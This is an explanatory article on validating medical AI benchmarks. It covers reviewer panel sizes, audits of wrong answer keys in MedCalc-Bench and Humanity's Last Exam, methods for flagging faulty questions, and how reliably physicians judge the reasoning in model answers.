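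### More questions or more reviewers per question

A builder with a budget of 3,000 readings for a 1,000-question benchmark could have three reviewers read every question or ten reviewers read 300 of them. If 5% of the questions have defects and *p* is 0.3, the first plan finds about 33 defects under the any-flag rule. The second finds nearly all of the roughly 15 defects in its 300 questions. Covering every question is better for cleaning a benchmark, because defects in unread questions remain.

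MedQADE combines the two plans, although its physicians marked model answers rather than vetting questions. It has 3,800 questions based on flashcards that German medical students use, with five model answers each. All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 questions. Two physicians marked the answers to each of the other 3,600, and if any answer lacked a majority, the tenth physician marked all five answers to that question.

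The 3,600 questions have 18,000 answers, of which 2,770 had no majority label after two physicians had reviewed them. The tenth physician settled 2,537 of these but created 120 new ties. A new tie arose when one of the first two physicians had abstained and the tenth disagreed with the other. This left 353 answers (2%) without an agreed label.

When two physicians agree on an answer, a third can't overturn them in a majority vote, so consulting a third only when the first two disagree saves a lot of work. This method has two weaknesses. The same physician settled almost every dispute, so if that physician was unusually strict or lenient, it affected more than 2,500 labels. And nobody checked the answers that the first two physicians both got wrong. Judging by the 200 shared questions, two physicians both disagree with the majority on roughly 4% of answers.

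The large number of questions makes the models' scores more precise. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 66.0% right, with a 95% confidence interval from 64.4% to 67.5%. With only the 200 shared questions, the interval would extend more than six points either way. Researchers need the shared questions to measure how much physicians disagree and to compare an automated marker with a ten-person panel.

Research outside medicine gives conflicting advice about whether to spread a fixed number of ratings over more items or collect more ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between models using patterns from real ratings of offensive and toxic text. They found that five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and that for a fixed total, as many as 100 per item could make the results more reproducible.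 *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that even more raters are needed when the simulation accounts for each rater's habits across items. For one set of toxicity ratings, the best number per item rose from nine to 20.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) finds nearly the opposite for a different task, in which people judged whether descriptions of a neural network's components fitted various inputs. One or two raters per input worked best for most budgets. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for checking whether a model can replace human annotators, gets only modest gains from panels larger than three.

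Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the ratings are meant to measure. Homan and colleagues assume that an item has no single right answer, so they want to measure the spread of opinion, which a few ratings can't show. This assumption suits clinical dilemmas, but more opinions add almost nothing when a textbook can settle the question.

*CDTD-Agent* had 30 senior clinicians rate treatment recommendations from four AI systems and two doctors for a single diabetes case. Averaging 30 ratings gives a fairly precise measure of what such clinicians think of those recommendations, but one case doesn't show how the systems would do on other patients.

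### What two, three and five reviewers can support

Most published panels are small. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people rated model output. The median number of evaluators was four for patient education, three for medical exams and education, and only two for clinical decision support, where mistakes can do the most harm. The paper suggests that evaluators for clinical decision support are harder to recruit and cost more. Studies with more evaluators tended to have them rate fewer samples.

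*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), a later review of 71 studies, reports similar results. Twenty-two studies had one or two evaluators, 25 had three to five, 21 had six or more, and three didn't give clear details. In 51 studies, all the evaluators were clinicians from a single specialty, while only five studies used clinicians from several. Both reviews cover ratings of model answers rather than checks of benchmark questions, but benchmark builders recruit from the same pool of busy clinicians.

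The next table shows how the usual panel sizes would perform under the any-flag rule, assuming an average *p* of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The third column uses the mixture of obvious and subtle defects.

| Reviewers per question | Defects caught, all equally hard | Defects caught, some harder | Sound questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 51% | 45% | 10% |
| Three | 66% | 54% | 14% |
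| Five | 83% | 64% | 23% |

Two reviewers working separately are enough to identify disputed questions and give a rough minimum for the number of defects they missed. They can't settle a disagreement without a third person or a textbook, and they may miss half the defects. A builder who uses two reviewers can reasonably say that the benchmark has had a first check.

When each reviewer is usually correct, three is a sensible minimum for marking answers right or wrong, because a yes-or-no vote among three always produces a majority. Three reviewers give much less assurance that a question is sound. In the example, when some defects are harder to spot than others, none of the three would flag 23 of the 50 defects. Those 23 make up 2.3% of the benchmark, about 15 times the gap between first and third place in the Vals AI table for MedQA.

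Five reviewers, including at least one from the question's field, can support a claim that most of the noticeable defects are gone, provided someone then checks every problem they flag against a source. But five are too few to show that clinicians agree on a contested treatment. Even if all five choose the same option, up to 45% of clinicians could prefer another one, at 95% confidence.

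## Using models to choose which questions experts re-examine

Having three physicians read each of MedCalc-Bench's 1,047 test questions would take more than 3,000 readings, most of them of sound questions. To reduce this work, software can rank the questions by how likely they seem to be defective, and clinicians can review only those at the top of the list. The software can be a language model that checks each answer key or works out its own answer, or a program that compares which models got each question right. Clinicians still decide whether a question has a defect, but they never read the questions that the software ranks low.

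### The MedCalc-Bench audit

The most detailed medical example is the audit of MedCalc-Bench in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. The benchmark's makers had built its answer keys by using GPT-3.5 to match patient notes to 55 calculators, GPT-4 to extract the values each formula needed, and Python scripts to compute the results. They then reviewed the test questions by hand.

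In the first phase, the audit team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the existing keys. The model received the patient's note, the question, the key, the values GPT-4 had extracted and an explanation of the calculation, and it could search the web for the correct formula. The team ran it five times on each question and flagged a key if the model marked it wrong in at least four runs. They flagged 279 keys (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators.

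One of these keys gives a man's albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure of unexplained acid in the blood, as −2.75. The uncorrected gap is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, or 136 − 101 − 5 = 30. The correction adds 2.5 for each gram per decilitre of albumin below 4 and subtracts 2.5 for each gram above it. GPT-4 had wrongly given the man's haemoglobin, 17.1, as his albumin, so the script subtracted 32.75. An albumin of 17.1 is physically impossible, and his note doesn't give the real value, so the question has no answer.

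Another answer key applies the correction for high blood sugar to a woman's sodium level, although her blood sugar was dangerously low. The team also found that the script for calculating the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for level of consciousness, counted one value twice. A bug like this can affect every question that uses the script.

In the second phase, five new runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out each answer from the note and the question alone. They could search the web, run code, and answer "unknown". The team accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This produced 887 new answers and left 160 questions without one. Of the 887, 220 differed from the old key by more than 5% and 66 were "unknown". These 286 disputed questions make up 27.3% of the test set. The team considers this a minimum, because the 160 unresolved questions are probably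 hard ones with unreliable keys.

Three physicians on the team then recomputed 50 of the disputed answers blind, with one physician per question. The physician's answer matched the new answer in 37 cases and the old key in 10, so it matched neither in at least three. The average difference from the physician's answer, relative to the midpoint of the two numbers, was 72.7% for the old keys and 20.1% for the new answers.

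### How far to trust the 27%

The physicians recomputed the answers without seeing the old keys, so they couldn't defer to them, and their results are good evidence that many of the keys were wrong. But the results also suggest that 27.3% is too high a figure for confirmed errors. If the old keys were right in 20% of the disputed cases, as they were in the sample, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. Because the sample was small, the plausible range is roughly 18% to 24%. The true figure for the disputed cases could be lower still, because the team chose cases with especially large disagreements for the physicians, and smaller disagreements may more often be harmless.

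The team also used a looser standard for agreement with the physicians, which allowed whole-number scores below 20 to differ by one point. If the key was 3 and Gemini got 4, the key counted as a likely error, but if a physician got 4, the two would have counted as agreeing.

In some disputes, both answers are defensible. Many notes cover weeks of a patient's care, and the question doesn't specify which day's values to use. Answers can also depend on the guideline used to convert a methadone dose into its morphine equivalent. A daily dose of 80 mg converts to 960 mg under the older US guidance and 376 mg under the current guidance. These questions are defective, and fixing them requires specifying the date or the guideline rather than replacing one answer with the other.

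Only one physician computed each answer, so the audit didn't measure how often two physicians would have agreed. Some of the 13 cases where the physician and Gemini differed may be the physician's mistakes. If all 13 were Gemini's mistakes, and the other disputed cases were similar, about 74 of the 286 replacements would also be wrong. Replacing every disputed key automatically would therefore remove many errors but add some new ones.

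The evidence for the first phase is weaker. A physician picked seven flagged questions from his own specialty, read Gemini's criticisms and agreed with all seven. Reading the criticisms before judging the answer keys may have influenced him, and the sample was very small. If only two thirds of the flags had been correct, he would still have had about a 6% chance of picking seven correct ones.

The team treats the similar totals from the two phases, 26.6% and 27.3%, as a sanity check. But the same model did both phases, so if it misapplied a scoring rule, the mistake could appear in all ten runs. Extra votes add little when the errors are correlated. The totals could also be similar even if the two phases flagged different questions.

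The most important gap is that no physician checked the 601 questions on which the old and new answers agreed, or the 160 without a new answer. The team's estimate for the whole test set assumes that old and new answers were within 5% of each other on all 761 questions, even the 160 with no new answer to compare. The audit therefore found that many disputed keys were wrong, but it can't show how many others it missed.

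### What the new keys do to scores and training

In February 2026, the team tested four leading models on the 887 questions that had new answers. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old answer keys, and all scored substantially higher against the new ones. Better keys would raise the scores, but so would mistakes that the tested models share with the language model that wrote most of the new keys. The physicians' answers avoid this problem, but they cover only 50 deliberately difficult cases, which are too few to rank models reliably.

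MedCalc-Bench's makers have since released their own corrected versions. The audit team found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2. The difference can't be attributed to wrong answer keys alone, because the makers had replaced about 70% of the test questions and annotations. A MedCalc-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret without the version number, which Anthropic did not give when it reported 54.4% for the same model.

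Developers also use answer keys to train models, so the team tested whether a model trained on wrong keys would learn the wrong calculations. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions from MedCalc-Bench's training set. They rewarded one copy for matching the old keys and the other for matching Gemini's new answers. Before training, both scored 28% on the physicians' 50 questions. Afterward, the copy trained on the old keys averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9%.

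The 13.5-point gap is about seven of the 50 questions. The published margin of error, about 1.4 points either way for the better model, is too small to include the uncertainty from having only 50 questions, which alone would be about 14 points either way. On the 887 test questions the gap was 8.7 points, but the same Gemini process had produced both the training and test answers, so the second copy could also have gained by learning patterns in Gemini's answers. Its advantage was only about one point on MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench. The wrong answer keys probably taught the first copy some bad calculations but had little effect on its general medical ability.

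### Questions that don't fit the pattern

Recomputing an answer requires a model that can solve the question. Another method needs only a record of which models got each question right, which many benchmark operators already have. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) adapted it from the statistics of human exams in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's total score fairly summarizes its ability, so a model with a high total should be more likely than one with a low total to get any given question right.

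Suppose four strong models and four weak ones answer two questions:

| Question | Strong models marked right | Weak models marked right | Correlation between strength and being marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.77 |
| Wrong key | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −0.58 |

On the second question, the strong models all give the true answer and are marked wrong, while two of the weak models happen to choose the incorrect answer listed in the key. The resulting negative correlation makes the question suspicious. Truong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no question should have a negative correlation except by chance. For the expert reviews, they used a related measure, each question's average correlation with all the others.

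Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where they confirmed the most faults, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had real faults. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the questions from MedQA and from MMLU's clinical knowledge and professional medicine subjects.

A figure like 84% should be compared with the share of faults in a random selection. Earlier annotators had found 88 faulty questions among 997 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a random 50 would contain four or five. But Truong and colleagues also count grading faults, such as a program that rejects "$7.00" because the key is "7". With these included, about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were faulty, so a random 50 would contain about 15. Such grading faults should be rarer in multiple-choice medical questions, where the answer is a letter.

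The medical professionals found some clear errors. In one clinical knowledge question, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when it rises. In a professional medicine question, the patient had diarrhoea after taking antibiotics but also tested positive for *Salmonella*, which made two diagnoses plausible. Gema and colleagues' annotators had found only one fault per 100 questions in each of these subjects, or two or three in each full set. The medical professionals reported more, perhaps because they used stricter criteria, or because some faults are hard to see without medical training.

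The method needs many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. The method can also flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill. In their GSM8K tests, they compared three related statistics, and using any one alone left some faults undetected that the others revealed. A question that every model gets wrong has no correlation with anything, so benchmark builders have to look for such questions separately.

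### Re-examining questions that experts had approved

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from experts in dozens of subjects, including medicine. The questions received more review than those in many medical benchmarks. Leading models first had to fail each question. Several graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, organisers and expert reviewers approved the final version, and the public could report problems after release.

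As with MedXpertQA, filtering for difficulty tends to keep questions with wrong keys, and this made the reviewers' job harder. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions had wrong keys, models never matched those keys, and models correctly answered 80% of the sound questions. About 21% of the questions that reached the human reviewers would then have wrong keys.

An audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check all 2,500 questions. Several models also attempted each question eight times, so that in-house experts could re-examine questions where the models' answers differed from the key. The experts passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. For each correction, two expert teams each proposed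 a repair, models generated others, and the in-house experts made the final choice.

These numbers don't show the share of wrong answer keys, because some of the 1,143 questions needed changes only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. But the published scores allow an estimate of the share of questions whose wording or answer changed. Grok 4.1's accuracy rose by 9.1 percentage points on all text-only questions and by 34.8 points on the changed ones. If the changed questions account for the whole increase, they make up 26% of the text-only questions. The figures for four other models give almost the same share.

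In biology and medicine, about 97% of the faults in answers were plain errors rather than incompleteness or bad formatting. One question described a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's movements. In the answer key, the damage was in the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem. The experts changed this to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

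Grok scored 43% on the corrected questions, compared with about 24% on the rest. Many of the corrected questions were probably fairly easy and had got into the exam only because the original answer key marked models' correct answers as wrong. But models had also proposed some of the corrections, so the new answers may favour them. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

Physics is a clearer test because a reviewer can often settle a dispute by deriving the answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. Under the original grading, the model got 98 of them wrong on every attempt. Doctoral students in physics reviewed these 98 and blamed the question or its answer key for 86, the grading for four and the model for eight.

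One of the 86 questions, which the exam's reviewers had approved, has an error that takes no advanced physics to spot. It asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, and its answer key lists −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the quantities nor their ratio can be negative. The correct answer is 2 − √2.

The doctoral students saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have made them more likely to side with the model. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 questions separately and disagreed on 24. In 13 of these disagreements, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model, and a third reviewer made the final decision. Even if the model was at fault in all 13, the benchmark would still be at fault in at least 73 questions. That number could be lower if the AI's review sometimes led both students to make the same mistake.

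After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions that the students had judged faulty, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The rise isn't separate evidence that the questions were faulty, because removing any 86 questions that the model had failed would have raised its score to about 82%, even if they were sound. The 86 are 43% of the 202 questions. If the students were right about each one, the true share of faulty questions could be higher but not lower, because nobody reviewed the 104 questions that the model had passed.

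### Wrong keys that models reproduce

Most of these methods miss a wrong answer key when the model gives the same wrong answer, because its answer agrees with the key. In the statistical method, a question looks easy and sound if most strong models match its key, even when the key is wrong.

Reviewing only the questions that a model always fails can miss many faults, as Ansari and colleagues' data on a different physics benchmark show. Experts reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and similar materials, regardless of how the model had answered, and found faults in 30. GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all four attempts on only 14 of the 50, so reviewing only those 14 would have missed at least 16 faulty questions. Many of these may have lacked an assumption that the model guessed correctly.

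For medical questions, the loss depends on how often models match wrong keys. An earlier estimate for Med-Gemini on MedQA was 68%, though some of the supposedly wrong keys may have been right. The table below compares that rate with 20% for a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong keys. The model answers 97% of the sound questions correctly. Three reviewers then independently read every question where the model's answer differs from the key, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a wrong key.

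| | Model matches 20% of wrong keys | Model matches 68% of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model misses | 53 | 39 |
| Wrong keys among them | 24 | 10 |
| Wrong keys that at least one reviewer notices | 16 | 6 |
| Readings needed | 159 | 117 |

A single reviewer who read all 1,000 questions would find about nine wrong keys. Reviewing only the questions the model got wrong finds far more wrong keys per reading at either rate, but at the higher rate, 20 of the 30 wrong keys never reach a reviewer, so adding reviewers wouldn't help find them.

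A model may match a wrong key because it learned from the same outdated textbook as the question's author. If a language model wrote the key, another may misread the patient's note in the same way. Zhai and colleagues allow for this by treating disagreement with the key as a reason to look again, but they don't take agreement among models as proof that the key is right.

Unaided experts miss other errors. MedCalc-Bench still contained a haemoglobin value labelled as albumin after its developers had reviewed the test questions. Software is well suited to finding such mistakes because it can compare every extracted value with the note and repeat every calculation. Clinicians are better placed to notice that a treatment is out of date or that a case lacks a detail they would need at the bedside. Neither kind of review helps much when the clinicians and the model have learned the same wrong fact.

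These strengths differ enough that builders should use both, but they also need to measure what the software misses. For MedCalc-Bench, physicians could recompute the disputed answers and a random 100 of the 761 undisputed ones. If they found no errors in those 100, probably fewer than 3% of the 761 answers, or about 23, would have errors that physicians would notice. The two groups should be mixed, with the software's flags hidden, so that reviewers are equally suspicious of both.

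## Finding reasoning errors in model answers

A model can reason badly and still get full marks, even when the answer key is perfect. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an answer that works through a case in numbered steps and correctly concludes that the patient has an immature teratoma, a type of germ-cell tumour. But step five cites a blood result that isn't in the case, for AFP, a protein that some tumours release, and steps eight and nine rely on that result. A program that compares the diagnosis with the key would mark the answer correct, but a doctor who trusted the explanation would believe something false about the patient.

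A reasoning error is a false or unsupported step in a model's explanation, whether or not the final answer is right. An invented blood result is one example. Clinicians usually look for these errors, often in panels as small as those that check questions.

### Why explanations are harder to check than questions

Roy, Khatua and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had GPT-4 explain its choices on 5,072 MedQA questions. The explanations averaged 258 words, compared with 131 for the questions. An explanation of that length can easily contain 20 separate claims, some about the patient and some about medicine in general, and any of them may be false.

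Reviewers have less reason to doubt a model's reasoning when its final answer is right. Other errors are hard to spot because they are omissions. If a model recommends penicillin without asking about allergies, every sentence it wrote may be true, and the reviewer has to think of the allergy check without any cue from the text.

Reviewers also often have no reference reasoning to compare the model's with. MedQA, for example, stores only the answer letter for each question. Two good doctors can reach the same diagnosis from different findings, so a reviewer who would have reasoned differently must decide whether the model's step is wrong or just unfamiliar.

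Finally, models write well even when they are wrong. *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively fewer telling clues. GPT-4o-mini named the right diagnosis for 95.0% of the full cases, which included the diagnosis by name, and for 32.5% of the barest versions. Reviewers still rated the clarity of its answers to the barest versions at 0.88 out of 1.

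### Right answers with flawed explanations

The best-known study of this problem is *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4 with Vision, a model that is now obsolete. The researchers gave it 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that asks doctors to interpret a medical image. They told the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, each in its own section.

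Nine physicians, one per specialty, marked the results, so each answer was marked by a single physician. They could see the journal's official answer and explanation, and graded each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The model chose the right option for 81.6% of the questions, or about 169. In 35.5% of these, about 60, the physician found a flaw in at least one section.

The model's image descriptions were faulty in 27.2% of the cases it answered correctly, its reasoning in 12.4% and its recalled knowledge in 8.9%. In one case the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis, a severe form of the disease, but didn't recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause. In another it picked the right answer about a patient's pupils without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar-looking sign of syphilis. A doctor who applied that reasoning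 to another patient might get the diagnosis wrong.

"Partially correct" can mean that the model missed only a minor detail, so 35.5% is an upper estimate of how often a right answer rested on reasoning that should worry a clinician. This estimate covers only the flaws that the reviewers noticed.

Jin and colleagues had the 34 general internal medicine cases marked a second time to test how much the marks depended on the reviewer. Cohen's kappa was 0.70 for the reasoning, 0.56 for the recalled knowledge and 0.47 for the image descriptions. Physicians agreed least on the image descriptions, which also had the most flaws, so nine different physicians might have produced a noticeably different total.

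### What nine reviewers can show

The physicians also answered the questions themselves before marking the model's answers. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more hidden flaws (rank correlation 0.917). If this correlation reflects skill, the weaker reviewers missed flaws that stronger ones would have caught, and the true share is above 35.5%.

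Randomly shuffling the nine specialties would produce a correlation this strong well under 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The exact strength is less certain, since any value from about 0.65 to 0.98 would fit the data.

The bigger problem is that each specialty had only one reviewer, so nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the reviewer or the specialty. The model may have made more mistakes in the specialties where physicians find the quiz easier. A careful reviewer may also score well on the quiz and object to trivial errors. Some of the percentages are also based on very few answers, since neurology and cardiology had only 13 questions each.

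Nine reviewers are enough to show that physicians find many flaws in the reasoning behind correct answers, and their results give some reason to suspect that the number of flaws found depends on the reviewer. To test whether skill explains the difference, several specialists in the same field would have to mark the same answers. The case for skill would be much stronger if those who scored best on the questions still found the most flaws and a later check confirmed that the flaws were real.

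The result is also worrying because the physicians had the official explanation when they marked the answers. If the weaker physicians did miss flaws, the explanation didn't make up for their gap in knowledge.

### Wrong answers that reviewers found reasonable

Roy and colleagues studied the opposite case, questions that GPT-4 got wrong. It chose the wrong option for 919 of their 5,072 questions, and they asked 44 annotators to explain the errors in a random 300 of those. The annotators came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. All had a degree in medicine or a related field, three quarters had worked in a clinical setting, and just over half had taken or passed the US licensing exam.

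Three annotators read each explanation alongside the correct answer. They could assign seven types of error or call the response reasonable, meaning that it contained no false facts or flawed logic. At least two annotators agreed on a label for 191 of the 300 answers, and they called 28.8% of these, about 55, reasonable. That is about 18% of the whole sample, though some of the other 109 answers may have looked reasonable to one annotator.

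The most common error the annotators identified was sticking with a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4 would commit to an answer early and then defend it. In one case it correctly recognised Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited nerve disease, and had to choose a true statement about it. It rejected the right option, that the gene is on chromosome 9, on the grounds that the gene is at a specific place on chromosome 9.

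Roy and colleagues take the reasonable-looking answers as a sign that convincing text can fool professionals. But some of GPT-4's answers may have looked reasonable because they were right and the answer key was wrong. Two of the 15 annotators who left comments disputed a key or thought GPT-4's choice was only slightly worse than the official answer.

The MedQA relabelling found wrong keys for 2.9% of the test set. If the rate were the same in the 5,072 training questions used here, about 147 of them would have wrong keys. If GPT-4 gave the medically correct answer to all of those, they would make up 16% of its apparent errors, or about 48 in a sample of 300. If it matched 68% of the wrong keys, as Med-Gemini seems to have done, the sample would include only about 15. Wrong keys could therefore account for roughly a quarter to most of the 55 reasonable answers.

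Five months later, Roy and colleagues put the 919 questions to GPT-4 again. It switched to the official answer on 27 of the roughly 55 questions where annotators had called its earlier answer reasonable, but on only 20 of the other 136 questions where its earlier answer had an agreed label.

Plainly wrong keys probably don't explain the 27, because medical reasoning wouldn't lead a model to switch to one, although the model could have learned the key from training data in the meantime. A model that switches so readily was more likely choosing between two close options. Some of those questions may have two defensible answers, and in others the annotators may have overlooked the detail that decides between them. Any of the remaining 28 or so could still have a wrong key. Looking up the questions in their original question banks, as Liu, Liu and Wright did for o1's errors, would settle many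 of them.

Faulty questions also affected the error labels. One question is about a liver biopsy, but the image is missing. GPT-4 wrote that it didn't have the image and then guessed Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The official answer points to a different inherited disease, which the image would presumably have shown. Roy and colleagues use this as their example of a model ignoring missing information. This is a fair criticism of the guess, but the underlying fault is in the question.

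### How well reviewers agree on single steps

In more recent studies, reviewers mark smaller pieces of an answer. Zheng and colleagues started with sound explanations and planted 14 kinds of errors in them, such as altering a number, reversing cause and effect, or deleting a safety check. Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. For 1,000 of the explanations, a second physician marked the steps independently and agreed with the first on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69.

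This is good agreement, but every explanation contained a planted error. The two figures imply that the physicians would have agreed on about half the steps by chance, so they must have marked about half as faulty. Kappa would be lower in ordinary answers, where faults are rarer. If each physician judged 92% of steps correctly, which would produce about the observed agreement, their kappa would fall to about 0.3 in answers where 5% of steps were faulty.

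Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, which eliminated 1,600 of 14,982 candidates. Some of those corrections were presumably mistaken. But the rule also discards valid corrections when the models can't detect the error, and those are the errors for which a benchmark most needs physicians.

M. and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.802 on 5,600 scores, again a sign of consistent marking. Two reviewers scored each of the 400 answers, two per case version, on seven aspects. The paper describes the reviewers as expert physicians, but two of the four were senior interns. The answers also ranged from diagnoses that the model could copy from the text to guesses based on almost no information. Wide differences in quality raise this statistic, and reviewers would probably agree less on a set of answers that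 were all fairly good.

Reviewers' agreement can also vary between parts of an answer. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow a patient's brain scans over time. Each case has six steps, from locating the abnormality to writing a final summary. Two neuroradiologists independently graded 60 steps from ten cases. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts small differences less than large ones, was 0.82 overall, 0.94 for describing how the abnormality had changed between scans, and 0.31 for the final summary.

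There were only ten final summaries, so 0.31 is a rough figure. A low value is still plausible, because a summary combines everything before it and reviewers can differ about what belongs in it. The overall figure of 0.82 may be too high, because it uses the grades one neuroradiologist gave when regrading the answers after the team had finalised the marking rules. Each reviewer spent about an hour in total, or a minute per step, which is enough time to compare an answer with a reference but hardly enough to reread a series of MRI scans.

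### Marking a calculation in stages

Medical calculations should be the easiest reasoning to check, because each stage has a definite answer. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) re-marked model answers to MedCalc-Bench by checking whether the model chose the right formula, took the right values from the patient's note, did the arithmetic correctly and gave the right final answer. An answer had to pass all four checks. Under this marking, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

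Answers that were right for the wrong reasons may explain much of this drop, but not necessarily all of it, because Wang and colleagues also replaced the old 5% margin with a much stricter one. In the LDL cholesterol example, where the correct value is 128, the new rule would reject 128.4. An answer rejected over such a small difference may contain no reasoning error that a doctor would care about.

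Some answer keys were probably also still wrong. A clinician re-examined doubtful questions beforehand, and the team removed 108, about 10% of the benchmark. But the audit of the same benchmark by Gemini and three physicians suggests that around 22% of the original keys were wrong.

Two medical experts marked all four stages for a sample of 46 questions. They agreed on 95.7% of the final answers but less often on the steps leading to them, with agreement of 89.1% on the arithmetic and 84.8% each on the formulas and the extracted values. If disagreements at each stage were independent of those at the others, the experts would agree on all four stages for only about 61% of the questions.

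### A second panel that disagreed with the first

The weakest agreement comes from the most realistic study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026). It collected 539 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, with notes, laboratory results and scans. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 of them, settled on a diagnosis and wrote down their reasoning. Each pair then scored one model's answer to the case from 1 to 5 on four aspects.

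A second panel also scored 30 of these answers. Kappa between the two panels was 0.41 for the diagnosis, 0.32 for safety, 0.31 for reasoning and 0.15 for the differential diagnosis (the list of other conditions the doctor should consider).

The second panel saw only the model's answer and the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning, not the patients' records. If a model wrote that the chest X-ray showed fluid around the lung, the second panel couldn't check the X-ray as the first panel could. It could only check whether the first panel had mentioned fluid. The low figures therefore show how poorly reviewers can judge reasoning without the evidence behind it, and may be a poor guide to how well two fully informed panels would agree.

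The figures are also imprecise because they come from only 30 answers. The panels' reasoning scores had a rank correlation of 0.31, but the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. Three language models, which also had no access to the records, agreed with the first panel somewhat better than the second panel did. Across all 300 answers, their average reasoning score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the first panel's.

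But a marker may be able to agree with the first panel on reasoning without looking closely at the reasoning. Across all the models tested, the scores that the three language models gave for diagnosis and for reasoning had a correlation of 0.85. These three markers had the reference diagnosis but not the panel's reasoning, so they may have marked an argument down mostly because it led to a different diagnosis. A marker who does this will miss reasoning errors in answers that reach the correct diagnosis.

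| Study | Part with the highest agreement | Part with the lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Reasoning (kappa 0.70) | Image description (0.47) |
| Lan and colleagues | Change between scans (weighted kappa 0.94) | Final summary (0.31) |
| Wang and colleagues | Final answer (95.7% raw agreement) | Formula and extracted values (84.8%) |
| Bassett and colleagues | Diagnosis (kappa 0.41) | Differential diagnosis (0.15) |

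The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against one another. But the gap within each row is large enough that if a paper reported only one overall figure, readers couldn't tell where its reviewers were unreliable.

### When the model is better than its reviewers

All these methods depend on the reviewer knowing enough to catch the model's errors. HealthBench gives some reason to doubt this. In tests with models from September 2024, doctors who edited a model's answer could improve it, while doctors who wrote answers unaided scored lowest, according to The Decoder. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' answers.

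These results don't show that doctors can no longer judge such answers. As OpenAI acknowledges, doctors don't usually reply to patients in long chat messages, and a short, correct reply loses points for what it leaves out. Physicians also wrote the criteria, and the best model, o3, scored 0.60 out of 1 on them, so doctors with time to think had set many requirements that it didn't meet. The physician baseline in HealthBench Professional has the same limitation, because it compares one doctor's reply with a rubric that several doctors worked out together.

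A reviewer who would have got the question wrong is a more serious problem. The physicians in Jin and colleagues' study missed 46 of the 207 questions when they answered from memory, and GPT-4 with Vision got 36 of those right. When the physicians could look things up, they missed only ten, and their score rose from 77.8%, roughly level with the model's, to 95.2%, well ahead of it. References would give physicians a smaller lead over a stronger model.

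Bassett and colleagues took the 20 cases in which models and specialist panels disagreed most and asked their most senior specialists to decide. The senior specialists favoured the models overall, so the original panels may have been less accurate in some of these cases, even with the full record. A panel's diagnosis can therefore be a poor reference when a model disagrees with it, which is when marking matters most. Because the cases were chosen for extreme disagreement, the result doesn't show that models beat specialists on typical patients.

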